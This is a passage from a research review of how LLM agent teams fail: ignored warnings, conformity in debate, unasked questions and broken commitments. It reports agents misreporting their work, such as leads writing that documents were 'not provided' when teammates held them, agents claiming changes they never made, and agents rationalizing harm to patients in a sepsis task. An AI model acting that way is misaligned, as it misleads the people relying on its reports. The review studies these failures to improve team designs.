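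The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals. The program should catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the average cost should stay at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, the program has to treat at least 27, which costs

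(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. Both goals cannot be met, so the agents have to choose between them. The researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

Teams caught a smaller share of cases than single agents running on the same model. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

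An LLM annotator read the traces and recorded what agents did when they saw that the program was missing patients:

- An agent deflected the problem if it agreed that the problem needed fixing and assigned the job to another agent or role.
- It rationalized the problem if it argued that no fix was needed.
- It ignored the problem if it saw the harm and did neither of these things, nor tried to fix it.

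The annotator had to support each positive label with a word-for-word quotation from the trace, a stricter standard than MAST's. Silence cannot be quoted, so the annotator could only infer it from the absence of the other responses.

This is a little broader than ignored input, because an agent could learn of the harm from its own test as well as from a teammate's report. It also applies only when some agent noticed the harm, which in ordinary teams happened in only 27 percent of runs, averaged across the models.

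Srinivasan and colleagues estimated the single agent's advantage over the team at 24 points, averaged across models. To see how much these behaviours explain, they compared runs that were alike in whether anyone had tested the whole program and noticed harm, and the advantage fell to 17 points. It fell to 4 when they also accounted for whether anyone tried to fix the harm. Failure to act therefore accounts for a large part of the gap, though this analysis is correlational because the researchers did not control which runs included an attempted fix.

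#### Naming a responsible agent

The most effective single change was having the manager name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file. On average, teams with a safety lead caught 26 points more of the cases than ordinary teams, which brought them level with the single agent. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points.

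The researchers also tried telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety, requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager, and having agents review each other's work, but these measures did not reliably close the gap. Unlike them, appointing a safety lead gave one agent both the duty and the permission to act.

The result only partly carried over to a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. A safety lead alone gained less than 2 points, which could easily be noise. With the written specification the gain was 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. Agents noticed harm in only about 7 percent of the ordinary teams' runs, so there were fewer runs in which diffusion of responsibility could occur. All the models were Claude models, and other families may behave differently.

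### Giving up a right answer

The opposite of ignoring input is deferring to a colleague who is wrong. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among three agents on common-sense questions, general knowledge and school mathematics. The agents answered alone, then saw each other's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. The majority answer became the group's answer. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small by today's standards.

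Debate lowered accuracy on the common-sense questions in every combination of models, compared with a majority vote on the first answers. With two Llama agents and a weaker Mistral agent, accuracy fell from 58.2 to 50.2 percent. The effect in mathematics was mixed, and accuracy rose from 88.4 to 92.8 percent with one GPT agent and two Llama agents.

Agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. This comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, because an agent that starts out 90 percent correct has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The fall in group accuracy is better evidence against debate. Agents were most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent agreed with it, which is the position of the correct minorities in Pitre and colleagues' debates.

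Wynn and colleagues then tried a prompt that promised agents a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise it. The prompt did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested how a single message affects a receiving agent that already has all the evidence it needs, such as the relevant passages or the layout of a database. They compared the receiver's answers with and without a draft from another agent. Of the 2,667 questions the receiver answered correctly without the draft, it got 297 (11.1 percent) wrong with it, and the rate reached 32 percent for one pairing of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases they examined, the receiver adopted the other agent's specific wrong answer. Describing the message as unverified tool output instead of a teammate's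 work made no difference, and neither did telling the receiver to put evidence first.

#### Why "listen to your teammates" is not enough

It might seem that the cure for ignored input is to instruct agents to take each other more seriously. The reviewer example shows the problem. Suppose such an instruction makes the reviewer adopt its colleague's answer in a share *h* of their disagreements, without regard to who is right. Over 100 changes, it gains 7*h* right answers and loses 27*h*, so the net effect is

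7*h* − 27*h* = −20*h*

If *h* is one half, the team has ten fewer right answers. The same instruction would help an executor with a much stronger advisor. Unless an agent can tell when it should yield in a disagreement, instructing it to defer or to stand firm reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

*Group Perspective Matters* measured both errors in debates among agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B. Harmful conformity means that a correct minority adopts the answer of a wrong majority, and beneficial conformity means that a wrong minority adopts the answer of a correct majority. The results below are for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

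| Debate method | Accuracy | Harmful conformity | Beneficial conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate (MAD) | 68.8% | 41.7% | 79.3% |
| DMAD | 72.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% |
| DEAR | 80.8% | 18.3% | 86.7% |

DMAD made agents harder to mislead and also harder to correct. Another method made them easier to correct but also easier to mislead on a set of science questions, where beneficial conformity rose from 74.5 to 79.5 percent and harmful conformity from 22.5 to 62.5 percent. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) introduces DEAR, which adjusts how the debaters relate to each other as the group's state changes. DEAR improved both measures on all four datasets, so the trade-off is avoidable, at least for this model. *Free-MAD* (2025) similarly warns that prompting agents to resist conformity can make them stubborn on simple tasks, and recommends choosing the mode of debate to suit the task.

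### Repairs

#### Required acknowledgement

A system could require agents to respond to each message explicitly. Chugh and colleagues propose that the software connecting the agents enforce such norms, for example that an agent must answer every meeting proposal with an acceptance or a counter-proposal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a message format in which agents mark a reply as an acceptance, rejection or confirmation and identify the message it answers. Neither source tests whether its design reduces ignored input.

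Explicit rejections would at least make traces easier to read, because an agent that has to give a reason for rejecting a message leaves evidence that it considered the message, while a bare confirmation shows only that the agent received it. Confirmations can also prolong an exchange. When Chugh and colleagues had two GPT-5.4 agents arrange one meeting, the agents exchanged 162 messages on average, largely because they kept acknowledging each other's acknowledgements after the booking.

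#### Preserved dissent

Pitre and colleagues recommend checking minority answers before a group decides, but they did not test this. Some experiments have tested a simpler measure, keeping an agent's own earlier answer in its context. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B gave in to a majority on 8 percent of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 percent when it could not. The two conditions also differed in other ways, so the earlier answer may not explain the whole gap. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, letting the receiver answer first did not protect it from a wrong message.

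Another approach is to pass on the evidence without the sender's verdict. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that forwarding the original sentence of evidence let the receiver weigh it for itself, while forwarding the sender's own sentence also conveyed the sender's preferred answer and reduced accuracy. Passing on only the evidence should help with both errors, since the receiver gets the fact that might correct it and is under less pressure to agree.

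#### Checks before finalizing

The delivery consultation in Sowietzki and colleagues' system is a tested check of this kind. The advisor reviews the solution, and if it finds the work off track, the executor can revise once more. While ARIA was learning, it sometimes chose at random whether to consult, which allows a fair comparison. On SWE-bench, a first consultation at delivery raised the estimated chance of success by 54 percentage points when the latest output showed no errors, with a confidence interval from 15 to 85. If the executor had already received advice, the gain was 24 to 32 points. So the check helps considerably even though the executor often ignores it. The system allows a revision but doesn't require one, so a natural next step would be to make the executor answer each objection before submitting, but nobody has tested that here.

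*SWE-Protégé* (2026) trains the executor, a small model, to ask a stronger model for guidance and act on it.

Pitre and colleagues instead trained a model to predict errors one round before they begin, using patterns of agreement and changes of answer. When predicting failures to recover after a disagreement, the model was correct in 58 percent of debates, compared with 55 percent for never warning. For premature consensus, it was correct in 66 percent, compared with 56 percent. The researchers did not test whether acting on the warnings would prevent the errors.

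Gong and colleagues worked out how accurate a filter would have to be before it was worth removing suspect messages. On a database task, removing a wrong message gained 10.9 points of accuracy and removing a right one cost 20.7. If a fraction *p* of the removed messages are really wrong, the filter breaks even when

10.9*p* = 20.7(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.66. On a set of multi-step questions, where the gain was only 1.7 points and the cost 25.4, the filter would have to be right about 94 percent of the time. These gains come from experiments in which the researchers already knew which messages were wrong.

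## Questions that are not asked

An agent that lacks a fact can ask a colleague for it instead of waiting to be told. An unasked clarification is a failure to ask, and the term covers two kinds of omission with different causes.

Sometimes an agent receives an ambiguous instruction and acts on one reading without asking which the sender meant. Whoever wrote the instruction normally knows the answer, so the agent knows whom to ask. The hard part is noticing the ambiguity. "Use the latest report" seems clear until the agent finds two reports with the same date, and an agent that opens the first one it finds never learns that there is a second.

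At other times the agent knows what it has to do but lacks a document or record that a peer holds. The gap is often obvious, for instance when an assignment mentions eight attachments and the agent's folder contains four. But the agent doesn't know whether anyone has the other four, or who does.

MAST's failure to ask for clarification covers both omissions, so its counts do not show which is more common.

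### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the loss it can expect to avoid is greater than the cost of asking. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, state this rule for agents that work for people, and they count interruption, delay and lost trust among the costs. They measured the value and the cost of questions separately and left the combined calculation for later work. A simple version is to ask if

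*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent will go wrong if it doesn't ask, *q* is the probability that asking produces the right answer, *L* is the loss from going wrong, and *c* is the effort of asking. The formula assumes that an unsuccessful question does no harm beyond *c*. The numbers below are illustrative, with *L* and *c* in minutes of work.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *L* | *c* | Expected loss avoided | Ask? |
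|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete the old records", with two possible cut-off dates | 0.2 | 0.9 | 120 | 2 | 21.6 | Yes |
| Choosing a date format for an internal note | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | No |
| A missing contract that one of four peers may hold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| The same contract, with eight peers to ask | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 | 16 | 12 | No |

Uncertainty alone is not enough reason to ask a question. The agent is less sure about the date format than about the cut-off date, but asking about the format takes two minutes and saves only about 15 seconds. An agent that asked 100 such questions would waste nearly three hours.

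In the contract examples, *q* is the chance that some peer has the contract, and the agent has to ask every peer, which takes two minutes each. With eight peers, the search takes more time than it is worth, unless the extra peers make it more likely that someone has the contract. A directory that listed what each peer holds would cut the search back to two minutes, and asking would again be clearly right.

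The agent may also have an easier option, such as looking in another folder. The rule is only as good as the agent's estimate of *p*, which was probably close to zero for the Supervisor that used a password as an access token.

### Documents that a peer holds

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* provides the best evidence on the second omission. Its taxonomy, A²-Failures, has 20 failure modes and draws on more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios. Each agent ran in an isolated container with its own files, tools and credentials. It could list the other agents, send them messages and wait for replies, and the lead agent could also submit the finished work. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, two versions of GPT-5.6 in Codex, and Grok 4.6 in Cursor.

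Four of the eight scenario families, with 374 scenarios in total, are cooperative, while some of the other scenarios set buyers against sellers. In the largest cooperative family, a lead agent prepares a legal document with the help of specialists who hold some of the files. The researchers varied whether the assignment identified the specialist who held the missing documents. Leads tended to contact the specialists when it did but often contacted nobody when it did not, although the directory of agents was available either way.

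In one run, a Codex lead had to write a memorandum about a fee letter. It had two documents, noticed that the commitment letter and several others were missing, and decided to base the draft on what it had. The communications analyst had the commitment letter, but the lead contacted none of its three specialists. Its memorandum warned that the commitment letter might already contain one of the terms under discussion.

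In 46 runs, Codex leads sent no messages and never mentioned the other agents. These leads do not seem to have weighed the downsides of asking and decided against it. Claude leads sometimes gave reasons. One concluded that the listed agents had "no role in this deliverable". Another saw no reason to send confidential work to colleagues who hadn't requested it, which confuses asking for a document with giving one away. A lead can ask whether a colleague has a file without revealing much.

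Leads sometimes asked without a hint. A Codex lead writing an antitrust briefing paper found only four of the eight source documents mentioned in the assignment. It listed those four and asked whether the communications analyst had the others or any messages identifying them.

#### "Not provided"

When an agent doesn't ask its teammates for information, the finished work can contain a false statement. In a comparison of market-share estimates, a Codex lead wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report and a set of sales data because nobody had provided them. The technical specialist had the report and the financial analyst had the data, but the lead had contacted neither. In a zoning case, the lead wrote that it had no text of the local ordinance, although the only other agent on the team had excerpts from it.

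The researchers call this a "confident false missing." It is worse than a gap because a client who reads "not provided" would conclude that the team never had access to the document and might look for it elsewhere.

The same failure occurred in the customer-relations scenarios, where a coordinator settles a customer's case using records that other agents hold. One coordinator marked a case as pending and blamed four other functions, including marketing, for not issuing their records. None of the four messages it sent during the run went to the marketing agent.

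#### Filing before the reply

Some leads asked for views but didn't wait for all the replies. In another run of the market-share comparison, a Cursor lead asked the financial analyst and the technical specialist for their views. The technical specialist, who had the expert's report, wrote to the financial analyst before answering. The financial analyst replied to the lead, and the lead filed the memorandum. When the technical specialist tried to send its assessment, the exchange had already closed.

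The lead filed with a request outstanding in a larger share of runs as team size increased. Larger teams have more requests open at any moment, and the specialists' questions to each other take time. The messaging system also gave the lead no way to tell whether a colleague was still working or would never answer.

A third mistake is asking for the wrong thing. Some leads needed to know what information a specialist had, but instead sent it a summary of their own documents and requested an analysis. One specialist replied that it had a single email and listed the files it lacked, which at least showed the lead what was missing. Other specialists based their analysis on assumptions and never mentioned that they lacked the files.

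#### How much these runs can show

The researchers present their findings as evidence of which failures occur, not how often they occur across models and programs. They designed the scenarios so that no agent could finish alone, so a precise rate would mean little. Each model family ran in only one agent program, so a difference between Codex and Claude leads may come from the program's instructions as much as from the model. Much of the tagging was automated, and people checked the most important tags.

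The effect on the quality of the work is also uncertain. In five of the published examples, a legal lead contacted nobody and still scored between 0.74 and 0.91 out of 1. The scoring counts how many required points the final document covers, so a long memorandum can score well using only the lead's own files. Teams whose lead reached every specialist scored higher than other teams in the same scenario, but much of the advantage came from which lead they had. A false "not provided" in the document would barely lower its score, so the scores probably understate the harm.

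Asking more questions does not fully solve the problem. Some coordinators kept sending the same request to colleagues who had already said the item was unavailable. In scenarios where new agents joined over time, whole teams kept asking each other questions and never submitted anything.

A team can also ask the right agent the right question and fail because the reply is wrong. This happened in a test where only one agent could reach the web. That agent told the others that it could not look anything up because its built-in browsing tool had refused two requests, but it never tried the command line. In another run, an agent with the same access used the command line and found the answer at once.

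### Unclear instructions, and what agents ask people

The evidence on unclear instructions comes from agents that could put questions to a simulated user, played by a language model. Pu and colleagues made 285 task variants from three existing benchmarks by removing a piece of information from each, such as the goal, a threshold or the location of a file. The models could usually complete the original tasks or at least make good progress on them. The agent had a tool for asking questions, and the simulated user knew the original wording but answered only questions about what was missing.

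The table shows how often each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

On the tool-use tasks, asking questions raised the share of variants that the models solved at least once in three attempts from 39–47 percent to 65–78 percent.

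On software repair, GPT-5.2 rose from 69 to 91 percent when it could ask questions, the largest gain of any model. Sonnet 4.5 scored 79 percent without asking and did no better when it could ask, because it rarely did. This was partly reasonable, since a repository often contains the missing information. In 35 of these 100 variants, agents could reliably infer what the researchers had removed. But GPT-5.2's final score suggests that Sonnet left useful questions unasked.

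A language model also judged the quality of the questions. In trials where the agent asked at least one question, it found needless questions in 38 percent for GPT-5.2 and 8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, and too few questions in 21 and 31 percent respectively. These figures leave out the clearest cases of under-asking, in which the agent never asked at all, so the 31 percent understates how often Gemini 3 Flash asked too little.

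Agents overlooked a missing detail more easily when Pu and colleagues replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file", and they often made a confident wrong assumption. The gap may be easier to see when the detail is deleted altogether.

#### The price of the person's time

Pu and colleagues also varied how they described the user to Sonnet 4.5. When the instructions described a busy executive who should not be disturbed without good reason, the model asked 124 questions over 300 trials, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When they described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, and the score rose by 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124.

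The model therefore asks less when questions would burden the user more, at least when its instructions describe that burden. It also asked more when it needed to. With the waiting user, it asked about one question per trial on tasks that agents always failed without the missing information. With the busy executive, it asked about one question in every five trials on tasks where agents could infer that information.

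#### Paired cases

An agent that asks about everything would never miss a necessary question, so a fair test must include tasks where it should proceed without asking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous action or a broken tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the original task and holds back on the changed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25 percent.

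The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. Across models, agents went ahead correctly 80.6 percent of the time and held back correctly 59.1 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap between the two rates, at 91.7 and 43.6 percent.

Two task categories resemble unclear instructions. The best model got 69.4 percent of pairs right on tasks with a missing detail, and the best result on tasks with an ambiguous action was 53.3 percent, about 16 of 30 pairs. With so few pairs and one run of each task, the ranking of models within a category is mostly noise, but every model did poorly on ambiguous actions.

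Liu and colleagues count both refusals and clarifying questions as holding back, so their scores don't measure asking alone. A model could score well by declining and leaving the user to work out what was missing.

When an agent asks also matters. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. By then, asking a question could not recover the seat. In the rule, *L* jumps when the agent takes an action it cannot undo, so the agent should check its reading of the instruction just before such an action.

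### Does this carry over to agents asking agents?

The decision rule carries over, but the numbers change. Rearranged, it tells the agent to ask whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*qL*). Suppose a mistake costs 60 minutes and a reply settles the matter 90 percent of the time. If interrupting a person costs 10 minutes, asking pays when the chance of a mistake is above

10 / (0.9 × 60) ≈ 18.5 percent

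If asking another agent takes half a minute of computing and waiting, it is worthwhile when the asking agent's chance of being wrong is above 0.9 percent. If the other agent has only a 30 percent chance of knowing the answer, the threshold rises to 2.8 percent. Failing to ask is therefore harder to justify between agents than with people. An agent with a 5 percent chance of being wrong should ask the other agent rather than the person.

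A model's habit of asking users questions may not carry over to asking other agents. GPT-5.2 asked the simulated user something in 97 percent of its tool-use trials, yet the later GPT-5.6 models led 46 runs in which they sent their colleagues nothing. The tasks and programs differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. One plausible reason for the difference is that the agents in Pu et al. had a tool for asking the user questions, whereas the lead agents in the legal tasks had to work out from a list of colleagues that one of them might have a document.

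The simulated user is also an unusually good source, because it always knows what was removed and the agent always knows whom to ask. Chu and Shen's lookup task was similar, and asking first brought a perfect score there. In a real team, a colleague may lack the answer, wrongly believe that it lacks the answer, or still be waiting for someone else. Gains from asking people are therefore probably larger than gains from asking agents, even though agents are much easier to ask.

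The user in these tests is most like an orchestrator that gives a sub-agent an unclear instruction. The orchestrator can explain what it meant, or at least decide what the instruction should mean. But if it has misread the original request, it will give a confident but wrong answer to the sub-agent's question.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to tell agents to ask. The app agents in MAST's AppWorld team had such an instruction, and failures to ask still occurred. This is weak evidence against the fix, because in both traces it was mainly the Supervisor that failed to ask, and the Supervisor apparently had no such instruction.

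Li, Wu and Meng (2026) provide better evidence in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering. It asked for clarification on 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones, so being allowed to ask did not teach it when to ask. Its answers were still better than when it had to answer every question directly. When a prompt made it ask every time, its answers were worse than when it answered directly.

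#### AgentAsk

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the decision away from the agents. Their system, AgentAsk, is a small separate model that reads every message passing between two agents. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the current goal, the message, the names of the sender and the recipient, and the recent exchange.
2. It decides whether the message has one of four kinds of error. If not, the message goes through.
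3. If it finds an error, it chooses an agent to ask and writes one short question.
4. The agent's reply corrects the message before the recipient acts on it. AgentAsk can then ask again if the problem remains.

The four kinds of error come from an audit of 824 logs. In the table, "settled" means AgentAsk did not need to ask again.

| Error type | What is wrong with the message | Share in the audit | Settled by one question |
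|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | A needed detail is missing | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | A name or symbol no longer refers to the same thing | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Signal corruption | It passes on a wrong fact, unit or intermediate result | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Capability gap | The task has gone to an agent unsuited to it | 6.8% | 49.5% |

Only two of the error types in AgentAsk, data gap and referential drift, involve missing or unclear information, and together they make up 56 percent of the errors. For the other types, AgentAsk uses questions to check an agent's work, as a reviewer would.

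In the first of two training stages, a stronger model labels messages from logged runs with the error type, the agent to ask and a suitable question, and the small model learns to imitate these labels. Imitation alone achieves little, adding 0.4 points to the accuracy of a system called MasRouter on the MATH benchmark.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model gains 1 point for a question if no further question is needed at that hand-over, loses 1 point if one is, and gets 0 for not asking. It also loses points for asking repeatedly within a short stretch, gains a little for keeping to the required format, and gets a reward if the team's final answer is correct. This last reward counts for more as training proceeds. After this stage, the gain on MATH was 4.1 points.

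AgentAsk is rewarded when a question settles the matter, but it also decides whether to ask again, so it could earn this reward by dropping an unsettled question. The reward for the final answer discourages this, but it is not enough by itself. On a programming benchmark, a version trained with only the final-answer reward scored 79.7 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for no questions and 83.6 percent for the full set of rewards.

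Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk, which uses a model with 4 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions, to four multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o-mini. Average accuracy on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points. The headline gain of up to 4.69 points came from a version in which GPT-5 asked the questions, so AgentAsk got about three quarters of that gain for much less money. On school mathematics in MasRouter, GPT-5 added 34 percent to the cost and 29 percent to the running time, compared with 5 and 8 percent for AgentAsk.

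AgentAsk's extra cost stayed below 10 percent across the three systems with detailed figures. It added less than 10 percent to the time in 10 of 15 combinations of system and benchmark, and 19 percent in the worst. In a repeat with different random settings, accuracy rose in 19 of 20 combinations.

These results show that checking messages at the hand-over helps, but they are weaker evidence about asking. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. The first agent took a quarter of the whole book and passed on the result that 50 pages were left. AgentAsk asked whether "one quarter" referred to the remainder, and the agent corrected the answer to 60.

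The agent already had the full wording of the problem, and the question more or less contained the correction. Benchmark questions of this kind include everything needed to answer them, so no agent has to get a private document from another. Comparing AgentAsk with a reviewer that can comment on messages but cannot ask questions would show how much the asking itself contributed. A test on the divided legal files would be even more informative, but AgentAsk would have no message to read when the lead contacts nobody.

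#### Rewarding the reply

AgentAsk's training reward depends on whether a question resolves the issue. CIGAsk, the method Li, Wu and Meng propose, instead rewards a question by how useful the reply is. In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a figure from its tax accounts, without specifying the year. The table lists it for both 2018 and 2019, and the user means 2019.

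After the model has asked and the simulated user has replied, a separate reference model estimates how likely the correct answer is, once with the reply in its context and once without. The reward is based on the difference between the logarithms:

gain = log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without it)

Suppose the reference model gives the right figure a probability of 0.3 without the reply. If the model asks which period the user means and the user replies "December 31, 2019", the probability might rise to 0.9. The gain is log(0.9/0.3) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Li and colleagues multiply the gain by 0.3, so the question scores 0.33. If the model asks for "more context" and the user only repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.3 and the gain is log 1 = 0. In the published example, the generic question led to a wrong answer and the specific question led to the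 right one.

This reward teaches the model what to ask, but it doesn't cover runs in which the model asks nothing. A second reward covers when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking at least once about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets 0 for answering it directly.

The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

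| Rewards used, besides the one for the final answer | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Only when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Only what to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model rarely asks questions when trained without the reward for when to ask. It still asks without the reward for what to ask, but it learns less from the replies.

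Even the full method asks many needless questions. Only about 16 percent of the dataset's requests are ambiguous. If the 1,952 test requests have the same mix, the model asked about 270 ambiguous requests and 430 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its questions were unnecessary. That may be acceptable if the questions go to another agent, but a person would soon tire of them. Training also requires the correct answers and a label for whether each request is ambiguous, and all the results come from one training run per version.

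The reference model stays fixed while the other model learns. When Li and colleagues instead used the learning model to judge its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked questions about only 23 percent of the ambiguous requests. A changing judge gives the same question different rewards at different points in training, so the model has no stable target.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward to train a separate clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters. After each tool call an agent makes while handling a simulated customer request, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer something. They did let the model being trained score its own questions, and the training was stable. Their reward measures how much the customer's reply raises the probability of the customer's whole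 goal, adjusted for the goal's length.

Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. An untrained clarifier more than four times the size asked about twice as many questions and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23 percent.

As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on the number of questions, the success rate with one agent rose from about 15 percent to over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that needless exchanges fill the agent's history with distracting text. If so, the cost *c* in the decision rule includes lost accuracy as well as time, and even a question that takes no time can do harm.

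The simulated customer also had to be made less helpful. An obliging customer would reveal its whole goal in response to any vague question, so the clarifier would earn the reward without learning to ask well. The stricter version gives information only in response to specific, relevant questions.

Neither group trained its model on questions to other agents, though the reward could work there. A reply from an agent that doesn't have the document usually does little to raise the probability of the right answer, so a model trained this way would learn whom to ask as well as what to ask. The training would need many tasks in which information is divided among agents and the correct answer is known. Puzzles and database queries can supply such tasks, but a legal memorandum rarely has one correct answer whose probability a reference model could estimate.

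## Stated reasoning that does not match the action

An agent can have every fact it needs, reason correctly from those facts, and then act against its own reasoning. MAST calls this a reasoning-action mismatch. It accounts for 13.2 percent of the October 2025 labels, more than the other three breakdowns combined. Its classification as a failure between agents is also the easiest of the four to dispute.

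### Is it a failure between agents?

An agent working alone can also contradict its stated reasoning. The agents that Jha and colleagues studied had no teammates and still abandoned their stated plans. *Diagnosing with Insights* covers both single agents and teams, and its taxonomy groups the equivalent failure, "action mismatch", with failed tool calls as a fault in carrying out a decision. Teammates usually can't see an agent's private reasoning, and when they can't, a contradiction with that reasoning can't have misled them.

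The case for MAST's placement of this failure is that teammates plan around what an agent says it will do. If one agent tells another that its function will return a list and then writes one that returns a single number, the second agent's code breaks, although it was correct given what that agent had been told. A lone agent that changed its mind this way would have the new code in its history and could adapt.

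One way to tell whether a mismatch is a failure between agents is to ask whether it would have done the same harm if the agent had worked alone. The Phone Agent's login with an email address would have failed with or without a Supervisor. The function that returns a number would have done no harm without other agents. MAST's label covers both cases, but only the second is a failure between agents.

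### Three kinds of mismatch

An agent's action can contradict its private reasoning, as the Phone Agent's login may have done. This is visible only in a trace that includes the reasoning.

An agent's action can also break a promise it made to a peer. The reader finds this by comparing the agent's message with the work that followed. The promise is broken even if the agent had an excellent private reason for changing course, because the peer was still relying on the promise.

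An agent can also reach a correct conclusion and never act on it. In the pylint trace, the Navigator wrote the fix, but it never reached the Planner. This kind of mismatch is the hardest to label because no action contradicts the reasoning. An agent that ran out of steps may have meant to act later, and if the missing action is a message, the omission also counts as withholding.

### CooperBench

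The best evidence on broken promises comes from software development. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The researchers wrote a pool of features that could all coexist for each of 34 starting points in the code, and every pair of features from a pool is a task. In 77.3 percent of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict when merged, so the agents usually have to coordinate.

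Each agent works in its own copy of the code, sees only its own feature, and can take up to 100 actions. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. At the end a program merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features alone.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
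|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

These percentages come from the published counts. Khatua and colleagues summarize them as about 25 percent for the two leading models in pairs, roughly half the single-agent rate. The loss is large on every measure. They give the average as 30 percent in one place and 41 percent in another, where they adjust for task difficulty, and the raw totals for all five models fall by 46 percent.

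#### Why messages did not help

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, but it made almost no difference to their success rates. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9 percent of the tasks both with and without the messaging tool. Across the five models, the average success rate was 17.1 percent with messages and 17.6 percent without.

The messages did reduce merge conflicts. Under a plain merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4 percent of tasks with messages and 13.9 percent without. But when a plain merge failed, the evaluation tried keeping both agents' lines, and then had a small language model resolve any remaining conflicts. These steps rescued more of the pairs that had not communicated, and the advantage disappeared. The agents had mostly used their messages to avoid conflicts that a merge tool could resolve for them.

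In one case, two agents had to add options to the same function in Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. One option, `case_sensitive`, had to default to False. The agents exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words in all, mostly about which lines each would edit, and agreed on where the code would go. One agent correctly mentioned the default of False, but the other later reported the signature with a default of True. Neither noticed the discrepancy, so they never agreed on what the code would do.

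#### Symptoms

Khatua and colleagues developed a list of symptoms by reading failed runs, and then had GPT-5 label all the failures.

| Symptom | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | Both agents built the same thing, and one version overwrote details of the other | 33.2% |
| Divergent architecture | Incompatible designs lost functionality, even after a clean merge | 29.7% |
| Repetition | Long status messages added little new information | 14.7% |
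| Unresponsiveness | A direct question or request went unanswered | 8.7% |
| Unverifiable claims | An agent reported a change that its partner had no way to check | 4.3% |
| Broken commitment | An agent said a change was done, and it was missing | 3.7% |
| Dependency access | Nobody warned of a risk in how the merged modules load each other | 1.7% |
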